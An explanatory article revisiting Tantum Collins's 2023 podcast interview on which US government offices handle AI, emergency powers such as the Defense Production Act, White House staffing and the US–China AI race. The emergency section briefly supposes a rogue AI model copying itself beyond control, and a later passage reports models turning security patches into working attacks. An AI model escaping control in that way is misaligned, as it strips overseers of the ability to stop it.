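# Tantum Collins on how US AI policy is made: the 2023 80,000 Hours interview and how it has held up

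## Who is Tantum Collins, and which parts of the US government deal with AI?

Tantum (Teddy) Collins is a researcher and former White House official who has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) at a leading laboratory and in the US government. In October 2023, the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, released a three-hour interview with him about how the government deals with AI. *Tantum Collins on what he’s learned as an AI policy insider* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) contains the full transcript.

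Robert Wiblin, the host, said he seldom invites people in policy jobs because they usually can't share the interesting things they know. Collins could talk because he had left one White House post and had not yet started another. Between the two jobs, he also discussed some of the same subjects, including work in government and competition with China, on the technology podcast Unsupervised Learning. The conversation with Wiblin also covered AI's effect on the labour market and panpsychism (the view that almost everything is conscious to some degree), which have little to do with how policy is made.

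### From DeepMind to the White House

Collins started out in international affairs rather than computing. CSET's *Tantum Collins*, a profile from the Georgetown research centre where he once held a fellowship, lists a degree in global affairs from Yale, master's degrees in international relations and philosophy of science from Cambridge and the London School of Economics, and proficiency in Mandarin. He wrote *Team of Teams* with the retired general Stanley McChrystal, a bestseller about how the US military's special operations command reorganised itself while fighting Al Qaeda in Iraq.

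He then joined DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, knowing almost nothing about AI by his own account. He stayed five and a half years and ended as a research scientist leading the Meta-Research team, which used machine learning to guide how research was managed. The team looked for growing subfields and for universities that were producing talent, and it compared countries and laboratories. One of its tools used data on each employee's work to represent projects and new papers as points in the same mathematical space, then recommended the papers nearest to each employee's projects. Collins said that staff read a high share of the recommendations, but that nobody could measure how much the tool helped their research.

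The fellowship was at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies the security implications of new technologies. He then went to the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House office that advises the president on science and technology, where he was Assistant Director for Technology Strategy in 2021 and 2022. *Tantum Collins*, a profile from GovAI, another AI policy research group, describes his portfolio as AI and national security. He also coordinated with the European Union on AI and did some work on high-skilled immigration, a subject he had known nothing about.

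After OSTP he moved to London and planned to spend a year at Harvard. He wanted to study how machine learning might change state capacity (what a government can do and how well) and whether it could also help citizens keep a more capable state under control. The White House persuaded him to come back before the year began. Penguin Random House's *Tantum Collins* lists his second post as Director for Technology and National Security at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and security policy, and his current job as chief executive of an AI research startup. He has since co-written an article on AI policy, *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025), in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. Its author note dates his time at the NSC to 2023–2025.

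### What he was in a position to know

80,000 Hours published the interview on 12 October 2023 but probably recorded it in July. Wiblin mentioned that "a few days ago" OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had promised a fifth of its computing power to research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. OpenAI made that pledge in early July 2023. Collins's remarks about how things "currently" stood therefore refer to the summer of 2023, before President Biden signed his executive order on AI at the end of October and before the British government held its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November.

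Collins hedged often, and joked that disclaimers made up a quarter of what he had said. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the US government. He had spent about a year in the government and had seen what he called a "sliver" of it. He had not briefed Congress and knew little about it beyond what was in the news. He had not worked directly on emergency powers and was relying on public analyses.

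Collins's description of the NSC is also limited because, at the time, he had worked alongside it but never in it. His two years there came afterwards. He was a few weeks from starting a White House job when he gave the description, which gave him a reason to be tactful.

Wiblin's questions leaned towards existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, which Collins shortened to "x-risk". Wiblin disclosed that this is a central interest of 80,000 Hours and its biggest donor, the foundation Open Philanthropy. He and Collins distinguished misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, such as building a biological weapon, from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Collins thought officials would understand misalignment more easily as a principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to pursue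 your aims and not their own. AI ethics, as they used the term, covers harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

Misuse was the AI risk that best fitted the government's existing concerns. Parts of the security establishment had worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks for decades, so an official could take up the AI version without learning a new way of thinking. That helps explain why so many of the offices Collins describes are security offices.

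### Inside the White House

When asked who was responsible for the consequences of AI, Collins began with OSTP, where he said three teams had a strong interest in the subject. A small group worked only on AI. His own team, national security, handled many AI questions alongside other work. The science and society team wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 document about what people should be able to expect from automated systems, such as protection from discrimination. Companies are not legally required to follow it. Collins said the teams often worked together but had different outlooks and priorities.

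The NSC had a technology team that also dealt with AI. Collins said OSTP had traditionally done longer-term, more conceptual work, such as planning how the government should fund cures for a disease. NSC staff were closer to senior leaders' decisions, so their work had more immediate effect, but they spent more time reacting to events and less time thinking ahead. He called these "huge generalisations".

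Some of OSTP's work from those years fits the description. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, credits Tess deBlanc-Knowles, then a senior policy adviser at OSTP, with leading the 2023 update of the national AI research strategy. She also co-chaired the task force on a National AI Research Resource, a scheme to give researchers shared computing power and data. Both are long-term projects. Collins's own work at OSTP fits the description less well, since he called it "very operational" later in the interview.

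Dean Ball, who advised on AI at OSTP in 2025 under President Trump, saw the difference mainly as one of power. He said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that OSTP controls no budget and no important choke point in the policy process, and that it usually ends up as "little brother" to the much larger NSC. Before settling in, he sought out OSTP veterans of every administration since Bill Clinton's second term. They commonly advised him to befriend his counterparts at the NSC and take on some of their work.

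In late May 2025, while Ball was at OSTP, Marco Rubio, who was running both the NSC and the State Department, reorganised the NSC, and much of its technology work passed to OSTP by default. Ball inherited anything "vaguely AI-related". He now had to take half-finished executive orders to the agencies that would have to carry them out, which was very different from conceptual research. He thought OSTP gained standing within the White House but lost some with the departments, because a cabinet secretary finds it easier to resist a White House coalition that lacks the NSC. Ball estimated that OSTP had 25 or 30 people when he left, compared with the 150 or so he had heard it had under Biden.

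A year later the NSC had little formal part in the government's main response to AI. Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, reviewed that response office by office in June 2026. Its *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* covers an executive order on AI that Trump signed that month and a companion memorandum on national security. The order gives the NSC no role, but OSTP must be consulted or review drafts for much of it. Under the memorandum, the national security adviser reviews several documents before publication. Collins's contrast therefore describes the Biden White House as it looked from OSTP, and another president can change that arrangement within months.

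### Departments, agencies and Congress

Collins said that by 2023 every part of the government outside the White House had put out a statement mentioning AI. He named the bodies with large responsibilities.

Collins introduced the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as an agency that "does regulatory stuff", which is too loose. NIST is the Commerce Department's standards and measurement agency, and companies are mostly free to ignore its guidance on AI. Collins had explained this earlier in the interview with the example of the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's 2023 guide to finding and managing the dangers of an AI system. No law requires companies to use the framework, but he said many found it helpful because it gave them an agreed list to work through. Otherwise, he said, a compliance officer at a mid-sized firm who searched for advice would find a thousand papers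 on AI ethics, some about the responsibilities of users and some about a hypothetical AI that kills everyone to make paperclips.

The Commerce Department has since gained a body that tests AI models. It created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on Biden's instructions, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The center has voluntary agreements with the leading developers and tests their models for abilities relevant to national security, including in cyberattacks and biology. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

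Collins mentioned the National Science Foundation only to say that it funds a fair amount of AI research. He said more about the Department of Energy, whose role had surprised him. The department is in charge of much of the country's nuclear development and security, which brings it a very large budget and considerable authority in national security. Collins had thought it did "wind farms and things" before he joined the government, and he noted that he had not done all his schooling in the United States.

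Collins was right to single out the Department of Energy. It oversees 17 national laboratories, three of which (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) work on nuclear weapons. As Horizon points out, these three already have classified facilities and scientists who understand chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so they are an obvious place to test in secret whether an AI model could help someone build such a weapon. In 2024 the department and the AI company Anthropic carried out the first evaluation of a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) in a Top Secret setting. Other Energy laboratories run some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The White House site *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists a November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, which is now the department's main programme for using AI in science.

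He covered the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies in a single sentence, saying they "do various AI-related projects". That understates their role, at least by the standards of 2026. Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has an enormous research budget, buys much of the country's military technology and writes the rules on autonomy in weapons. It also contains the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks. Under the June 2026 order, the NSA's director decides which AI models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified test of their hacking ability. The director of national intelligence sets priorities for spying on foreign AI. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that the current director, Jay Clayton, has also been the president's AI "czar"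 since October 2026.

Of the parts of government that dealt with AI, Collins knew Congress least well. It had put AI provisions into "absolutely massive bills", and he believed both chambers had committees or groups on AI, but he was not sure what they did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently proposed a new AI agency in testimony to the Senate. Collins would not guess whether it would be created, but he agreed that in 2023 no body clearly coordinated the others.

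He did not present the list as complete, and some offices he left out have become important. One is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls on advanced chips. In June 2026, Commerce used the same kind of control to restrict foreign access to a particular AI model. Another is the Treasury, which had very little to do with AI policy until the spring of 2026. That spring, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks the same day. By June, the president had put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse through which companies and the government are to find and fix weaknesses in software.

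Horizon attributes this change in which offices are prominent to AI having transformed cybersecurity first, and expects other offices to become prominent if biology is next. Collins missed the Treasury, which is understandable, but his explanation of why responsibility was so scattered still applies to it. He said AI is too general to fit the subject areas around which the government is organised.

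## Who would act in an AI emergency, and how does White House work get done?

Collins said AI lacked a coordinator partly because the subject is so broad, but also because officials had only recently begun to deal with AI in its current form and the government had done little to drive the past decade of progress in machine learning. By contrast, the government built the first nuclear weapons itself, and the laboratories that design them still belong to a department with a budget and staff for the purpose. The government had nothing comparable for AI, so in 2023 each agency handled whatever part of the subject related to its existing work.

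### The emergency case

Wiblin then asked about an emergency in which an AI system has gone rogue or someone has used one to kill a lot of people. If almost everyone agreed that officials must get into the laboratories and lock the software down, who would have the authority to do it?

In the transcript that Wiblin and Harris published, Collins said that who responds to an AI emergency would depend on the kind of incident. One set of people would handle a weakness in computer security. If a laboratory's work were causing physical harm, the response might fall to anyone from the local fire department to the FBI or the National Guard.

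That works badly when an event is several kinds of emergency at once. Suppose someone steals a model and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. This is a cyberattack, a danger to patients and a crime. The people who best understand the model also work for a company that answers to none of the responders.

Collins was "relatively optimistic" that somebody in government could do something, because the powers existed. But they were "totally fragmented", since nobody had designed them with AI in mind, and he expected a fair amount of confusion at the start about which to use and who needed to coordinate with whom. A few days of confusion would matter much more if a model were copying itself or an attack were spreading than if the danger built up over months.

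Wiblin pointed out that a willing laboratory would make things easier, because officials could talk to its staff without first finding a law to compel them. Collins agreed, and he saw many ways the government could help AI companies guard their research against foreign spies and hackers, as it already does for defence contractors and some other sensitive industries, though he did not know the precedents well.

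### Could the government force a laboratory to stop?

The one law Collins named was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct companies to give priority to work needed for national defence. He recalled that the government had used it in the Second World War to make car manufacturers produce military equipment, and that Trump had invoked it during the pandemic to get ventilators. The wartime example can't be right, because Congress passed the Act in 1950, though it grew out of wartime laws. Collins remembered reading a paper that concluded a president could "probably not" use the Act to make an AI company do certain research or stop doing it.

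The paper was probably Baker (2021), *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a CSET policy brief that 80,000 Hours links to on the episode's page. Jamie Baker is a law professor and former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces. He was less discouraging than Collins remembered. He thought the Act plainly applied to AI, and that its reach depended on which of its powers a president used.

Title I contains the strongest powers. The president can require a company to fill a defence order before its other orders. The Defense Department does this about 300,000 times a year. The president can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence. Baker called that language "broad, if not breathtaking", but presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so nobody knows its limits. Title III lets the government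 offer loans, subsidies and guaranteed purchases to companies that build something the country lacks. Title VII lets it demand information from an industry, by subpoena if necessary.

If a laboratory refuses to cooperate, much depends on whether Title I covers work the company does not already do. Baker found that the text can be read either way. It clearly obliges companies to put existing government contracts first. It might also oblige them to accept new contracts, even for products they don't normally make, and the federal emergency agencies seem to think it does. During the pandemic, officials settled the matter case by case. Ford and General Motors, for example, teamed up with firms that already made ventilators.

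It is harder to use the Act to stop research than to order it. Baker wrote mainly about an emergency in which another country makes a breakthrough and the United States has to catch up, and the Act's drafters wanted to increase production of goods like steel and tanks. The closest thing to a way of stopping research may be Baker's suggestion that the government could claim first use of cloud computing in a crisis. That would leave a company with less computing power to train its own models, but it is an indirect way to halt a dangerous project, and the company could ask a federal court to block it. So Collins's "probably not" seems about right for stopping research and somewhat too confident for compelling it.

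Baker thought the power to demand information might prove as important for AI as the power to command, since officials could use it to anticipate breakthroughs. He found that the Commerce Department had last published an assessment of the American AI industry under this power in 1994. He wanted the government to test the limits of the law early, so it wouldn't have to argue about them in court during a crisis.

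President Biden used this part of the Act less than three weeks after the interview came out. His executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on their training of advanced models, the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and their model weights (a model's trained parameters). Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, points out that the order drew only on Title VII. Republicans still called it "overreach", and Trump revoked it soon after he took office.

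A Republican administration then threatened to go much further. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and said he would invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

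Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, thought the legality depended on what Hegseth wanted. If he wanted the same model without the contract's restrictions, the government could say it was buying an existing product on new terms, and Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the broad wording of the allocation power gave the government a slightly stronger case here. Making Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards would be more doubtful. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the Commerce Department's rules normally let companies turn down orders for things they do not supply. Courts might also treat training a model as a form of speech, which the government may not dictate. He compared this to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused to allow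 that, although the FBI was relying on a weaker law.

No court ruled on the matter. By that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat and chosen instead to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers the military considers a security danger. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reported that Anthropic would keep serving the military during a six-month transition and had promised to challenge the designation in court. Rozenshtein had already found it hard to see how one company could be both a danger to the military and so essential that the government had to compel its help.

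The dispute was over contract terms and nobody was in immediate danger, so it is an imperfect test of Wiblin's scenario. But it supports Collins's guess that officials would be unsure which powers to use. In one week, a single department turned to a 1950 law and then to a different tool. The dispute also showed that a threat can work even if its legal basis is weak, which Collins had not discussed. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth only needed to be credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour, and other developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms. The Act was due to expire in September 2026 unless Congress extended it again.

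### Did the government find a coordinator in 2026?

Anthropic's Mythos model confronted the government with something closer to the emergency Collins discussed, although no disaster had happened. The nature of the danger determined who responded, much as Collins had said it would. Treasury Secretary Bessent acted first because banks were an obvious target, and by June the NSA and the Commerce Department also had roles. The response was faster than Collins's description might suggest, but responsibility was still spread across several departments.

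In the autumn the White House tried to bring this work together. On 29 September Trump met the heads of AI companies, and several of them signed a voluntary accord that includes internal and external reviews of their work. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with the companies rather than regulate them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it as his new AI czar. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

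Clayton is a former federal prosecutor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists other members of the Force: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research and the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Bessent as members.

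This is much more than existed in 2023, and more than Trump had earlier in his term, when the investor David Sacks held the title of AI and crypto czar and his job was to advise on policy. Clayton runs a large organisation, as do several members of the Force. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, expected Clayton to lead discussions of technology and economic policy well beyond intelligence. By November, officials at Commerce's testing center had also been asked to report informally to a White House office.

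Even so, Clayton only partly fills the coordinating role Collins found missing. Trump described the Force's task as coordinating the government's "engagement" with consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, among others. That work is with people outside the government and doesn't obviously include telling the NSA or the Treasury what to do. The accord is voluntary, Congress has passed no broad law on AI, and NPR found it unclear what the appointment would mean for the industry. In Wiblin's scenario, Clayton would be the natural person to call the meeting, but those attending would still have to work out whose powers to use.

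The appointment also fits poorly with the administration's own ideas about management. Russ Vought, Trump's budget director, had told Statecraft that he disliked White House "czars" who take charge of an issue and overlap with the officials formally responsible for it. Trump's second administration preferred to work through cabinet secretaries. Clayton already runs part of the government, which reduces the conflict, but his formal authority is over intelligence, and most AI policy falls outside that area.

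### How work gets done inside

Knowing who was formally responsible would help an outsider only so much. Collins found the government much harder to understand from the outside than a technology company. When he joined Google, documents, videos and slide decks explained everything from the buildings to which team did what. In the White House, most of that knowledge was in people's heads. To learn how to use the office printer, staff had to find the person who knew, or wait for someone to dig up a five-year-old PDF that was half out of date. He joked about having to ask Jim, who was available only at 10:30 when he got his sandwich, and who knew nothing about the other end of the building.

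Collins thought only a small part of this secrecy protected sensitive information. He attributed the rest to old habits and to people who knew "how the building works" and liked the advantage that gave them. New arrivals therefore learned a lot from one-on-one coffees, usually after an introduction. Organisation charts were a poor guide. Some groups with dull names were extremely powerful, while some with impressive names were not. But Collins also said the White House was less like *House of Cards*, the television drama about scheming politicians, than he had feared.

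Dean Ball's account of OSTP in 2025, in the Statecraft interview, is very similar, although Ball served a president of the other party. He had assumed he would need a promotion to "special assistant to the president" to get anything done, but found that nobody cared about rank below the very top. It mattered more whether people wanted him in the room because he'd say something useful. He said the chief of staff could not look more than about ten days ahead, so influence went to whoever could give a good answer immediately. A former official had advised him to visit the agencies in person, which he found enormously helpful.

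Ball also described a source of power that Collins did not mention, which is control of the draft. Ball "held the pen" for most of the drafting of the AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 strategy. Every agency sends comments on a document like that, and some of the comments contradict each other, so the person with the draft has to choose between them. An adviser with no budget and no authority over anyone can therefore decide a dispute between two departments. Tom Kalil, second in command at Barack Obama's OSTP, had taught his staff the same lesson with the phrase "own the paper".

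The two men differed over why information was so hard to get. Ball described having two hours to approve recommendations in memos that left out a "mountain of context", which he took as proof that the "deep state" was real. Collins would probably have blamed bad documentation and, to some extent, officials' ordinary protectiveness of their own areas. Their stories fit either explanation, and Ball, who had left the administration only weeks before, had as much reason as Collins to favor his own side.

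Turnover makes the problem worse. Collins found that government employees tended either to stay their whole careers or to leave quickly. Most White House jobs lasted 12 to 24 months, partly because of elections and partly because departments lend staff for fixed periods. When he left after 12 months, a significant share of the people he had met on arrival had already gone, taking with them whatever they had not written down. Wiblin suggested that a career official who disliked a plan could simply outwait a short-term White House staffer, as permanent officials do to their ministers in the British comedy *Yes Minister*.

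Later careers fit this pattern. Collins's second stint ran from 2023 to 2025, Ball stayed for only part of 2025, and Sacks, appointed in December 2024, had stepped down before Clayton took over. Former Biden officials told Statecraft's interviewer that they wished they had paid more attention to the "shot clock", the limited number of days a president has to get things done. With such high turnover, many of the people responding to an AI emergency would never have worked through a serious one together.

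Security clearances also affect who can take part in decisions. Collins did not think many decisions depended on secret information. But the most senior officials all have clearances and want to know as much as possible, so the meetings and briefing papers closest to their decisions tend to include classified reports. People without clearances can't attend those meetings or read those papers. He advised people who wanted to work on national security to find a job that came with a clearance, because it would make them much easier to hire for the next one.

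Getting a security clearance takes patience, particularly for people with ties abroad. Applicants list their foreign contacts and travel, then investigators interview them. The definition of a "contact" is so vague that Collins recommended paying a lawyer for an hour's advice. He could not see how investigators reached their decisions, but he suspected they had an incentive to be too strict. Officials get blamed for clearing one spy but probably never hear about it if they turn away fifty people with excellent knowledge of Chinese politics. If Collins was right, the system screens out some of the people AI policy most needs.

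### Who does the work

In 2023 Collins saw "a real dearth" of candidates for government policy jobs who either understood AI technically or knew the people who built it, though he thought things had improved over the previous few years. He partly blamed geography. Washington is thousands of miles from San Francisco, and each city has developed its own way of talking, whereas in London the government and technology companies are a Tube ride apart.

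Pay is another obstacle, which Collins did not mention. Baker reported that a new computer science PhD could earn up to $600,000 a year at a leading technology firm. The Defense Production Act lets agencies hire people outside the normal civil service rules, but the most they could offer was about $207,000 at 2019 rates. Baker suggested borrowing experts whose universities or companies would keep paying them, but Congress caps the number of people the government can borrow.

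Collins recommended that technical people who wanted to make the move start with someone of a similar background who was already doing the work. He named three organisations that could help. The Horizon fellowship pays people with mainly scientific and technical training, teaches them how Washington works and matches them with a government office or a think tank. The American Association for the Advancement of Science runs fellowships for scientists in government. The third was CSET, which he admired for having understood the semiconductor supply chain when few think tanks knew much about AI.

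Collins did not think everyone should go into government. Someone who loves theoretical discussions about computer science and hates wrangling people into big meetings would probably be miserable in a policy job. Wiblin worried that many people who had chosen AI companies over Washington had been wise to, because they would have "crashed and burned" in government. Collins agreed that temperament mattered but thought it had kept out more people than it should have, because quite a few could have done well in either place. He also encouraged policy people to join AI companies, although the companies' policy teams were already fairly well staffed. Those who did would have to decide how much machine learning they really wanted to learn.

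Since then OSTP, his old office, has shrunk to a fraction of its size under Biden, if Ball's figures are right, though Ball expected it to grow again. He argued that the smaller office achieved considerably more and that a bigger one would waste time on turf wars. Ten people working on biosecurity and ten on biotechnology, he said, would mostly fight about which issues belonged to whom. He may be right about drafting a strategy, which one person can largely do. But an emergency that involved hackers, hospitals and several AI companies at once would need many more people who understood the technology, and the White House would have to borrow them from the departments.

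## Is the United States in an AI race with China?

Part of Collins's work in every AI job he had held was to find out what Chinese developers could do and what their government intended. When Wiblin asked whether the United States was in an AI arms race with China, Collins said it partly depended on the definition of "arms race".

In 2023, AI development in the United States and China clearly resembled a race in some ways. The two countries were far ahead of all others in AI research and products, both were advancing quickly, and people in both argued that slowing down meant losing to the other.

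Governments run arms races, but private laboratories and universities were doing most AI work, and doing it more openly than weapons developers do theirs. Most Western laboratories worried more about each other than about Chinese ones. The United States and China were also each other's main research partners, and Collins said no other pair of countries produced nearly as much AI research together. He knew some security officials saw this collaboration as a leak of knowledge, but he hoped it might also be a basis for agreeing on safety standards.

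American and Chinese researchers have kept collaborating on AI. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition Through Research Output* found that in 2021, 28 percent of highly cited American AI papers and about 17 percent of highly cited Chinese ones were US–Chinese collaborations. China was still the top partner of American AI researchers in 2024, according to a study by the research-data company Digital Science, summarised in UKSG's *New report shows China dominates in AI research*. China depended less on its foreign partners than they did on it.

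However, governments have become involved, and "race" is a better description now than it was when Wiblin asked in 2023. The subtitle of Buchanan and Collins's 2025 article is about what America needs to "win the innovation race". In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese AI models. The committees' Republican chairmen wrote that China's State Council had ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

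### Counting papers

Wiblin suggested that the race might not be very intense, because the United States seemed to be years ahead. Collins doubted this, because he thought AI was too unpredictable and varied for one country to be simply "ahead".

His main evidence was research output. China had published more AI papers than the United States for several years, and he thought it published four or five times as many counting those in Chinese. The average Chinese paper was cited less, so analysts often compare only the most-cited 10, 5 or 1 percent of papers. Collins said China had passed the United States on all three measures, most recently in the top 1 percent. He also considered China "unequivocally more sophisticated" in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images.

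CSET's data support the general trend. China overtook the United States in its share of the top 10 percent of AI papers in 2016 and has led since. CSET's *Inside the AI research boom* (2024) reports that China had become the leading producer of research in more than half of AI's prominent fields. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers* found Chinese institutions on roughly twice as many AI papers as American ones in 2025. Collins is a former CSET fellow, so CSET's figures aren't fully independent of him. They also can't confirm his "four or five times", because CSET counts only papers with an English title or abstract, as Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) notes.

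Other measures favour the United States. CSET found that China's share of papers at 13 leading AI conferences rose from 13 to 31 percent between 2010 and 2019, but the American share was still 51 percent. American papers also attracted more citations from other countries. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET project, found that Microsoft's AI papers from 2019 to 2024 averaged about 105 citations each, compared with 62 for Alibaba's. But IBM and Amazon averaged fewer than Alibaba, so American companies do not lead consistently on this measure.

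A citation shows that another researcher found a paper worth mentioning, but not whether anyone used it to build a better product. A laboratory that keeps its best methods secret gets no citations for them. Country totals also depend on where authors work, not where they come from, and databases often count a joint paper once for each country. Paper counts are good evidence against the idea that China can't do original research, but much weaker evidence about who has the best models.

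### Have Chinese laboratories caught up?

Collins acknowledged that Western laboratories still held their early lead in large language models in 2023, but he gave several reasons why Chinese laboratories might close the gap quickly. AI research was unusually open, so followers could learn from the leaders. Chinese institutes employed more engineers relative to scientists, and the field had turned towards engineering. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to teach itself board games, might never have existed without "the 10 best people in the world at the same whiteboard", whereas spreading a huge model across thousands of chips was more of an engineering problem. The dominant approach might also change within two years to one that suited China better. On the other hand, he said, a leading laboratory might use its own AI to improve its research and pull further ahead.

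Chinese laboratories have come close to American ones in general ability. Their best models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run the trained parameters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337 on an index that combines many tests, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. When Kimi came out in October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only one model was ahead of it on another index from the same testing firm, and that no open-weight model had come so close to the top before.

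Raschka warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train for tests they have seen, so some of the apparent catching up may come from that training.

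The gap is also wider in hacking, the ability that most worries Washington. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry found that the leading open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months before. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute measured a gap of 4 to 7 months for slightly older Chinese models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The House chairmen wrote that one could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. These estimates differ by only a month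 or two, and even the longest leaves defenders little time, since in an experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet distributed into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

Collins was right that Chinese laboratories could catch up quickly, but his reasons have held up unevenly. Language models are still the dominant approach, so China has not needed a change of paradigm. His point about engineering seems to have held up better. Epoch AI found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Openness has partly shifted to China, since the leading American companies keep their model weights private and Chinese companies release theirs for free.

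The House chairmen wrote that federal investigators had found Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. Collins didn't include this way of learning from the leaders among his reasons. If the chairmen are right that much of China's progress depends on copying, Chinese laboratories could stay a few months behind for years but not easily get ahead. The chairmen wrote their report to argue for tougher policy, though, and it's hard for outsiders to tell how much of a model's ability came from copying.

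### Do chip controls set a ceiling?

Wiblin had also heard that a shortage of advanced chips would make China fall further behind. Collins found this plausible, more so than he once had. He used to think China's manufacturing skill would make the American lead in chips hard to defend. Then he learned how precise chipmaking machines have to be, and how many of their components come from a few US allies. China had spent heavily on making its own, with "only middling results".

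Even so, he thought export controls mostly raised China's costs. A developer without the newest chips gets less computation from each unit of electricity, but it can run older chips for longer and pay for the extra electricity. When the United States restricted sales of Intel's Xeon chips for Chinese supercomputers, he said, China responded by building an equally good supercomputer with its own chips, "just to prove a point". He probably meant Sunway TaihuLight, which became the world's fastest supercomputer in 2016. Wiblin added that such machines cost very little relative to national income. Collins agreed that governments could spend far more than companies do, and said China had long put enormous resources into large projects.

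Two years later, Buchanan and Collins called China's inability to make large quantities of advanced AI chips its "one devastating disadvantage". The emphasis has changed, but the two positions don't necessarily conflict, because the interview is mainly about the quality of chips and the essay is about their number. If a developer's chips are half as fast, it needs about twice as many to do the same work in the same time. So the remedy Collins described in 2023 only works for a developer that can get enough chips, a condition he didn't dwell on. The supercomputer was also an easy case because it needed a fixed number of processors, whereas an AI company needs more computing power for every customer it gains.

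The essay supports his earlier point about electricity. China produces more than twice as much power as the United States, so it can run inefficient chips more easily than most countries.

Moonshot's experience fits both accounts. Krywko (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, reported that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out. Moonshot had enough computing power to build a nearly leading model but not enough to serve everyone who wanted to use it. Publishing the weights partly eased the shortage by letting other organisations run Kimi on their own machines.

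This evidence is not a reliable test of the chip controls. The Trump administration cut China off from newer AI chips in April 2025 but reversed this in July, and Buchanan and Collins wrote that Beijing had also worked hard to smuggle in American chips. A gap of a few months might mean that controls do little, or that they were never tight enough to do more. In the long run, the race may depend more on money. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, rejects the simple view that China is sure to catch up and treats the future of open models as "more of an economics question" than one of ability. The House chairmen wrote that leading Chinese developers were running heavy losses and relying on state support.

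### Is China better at inventing than adopting?

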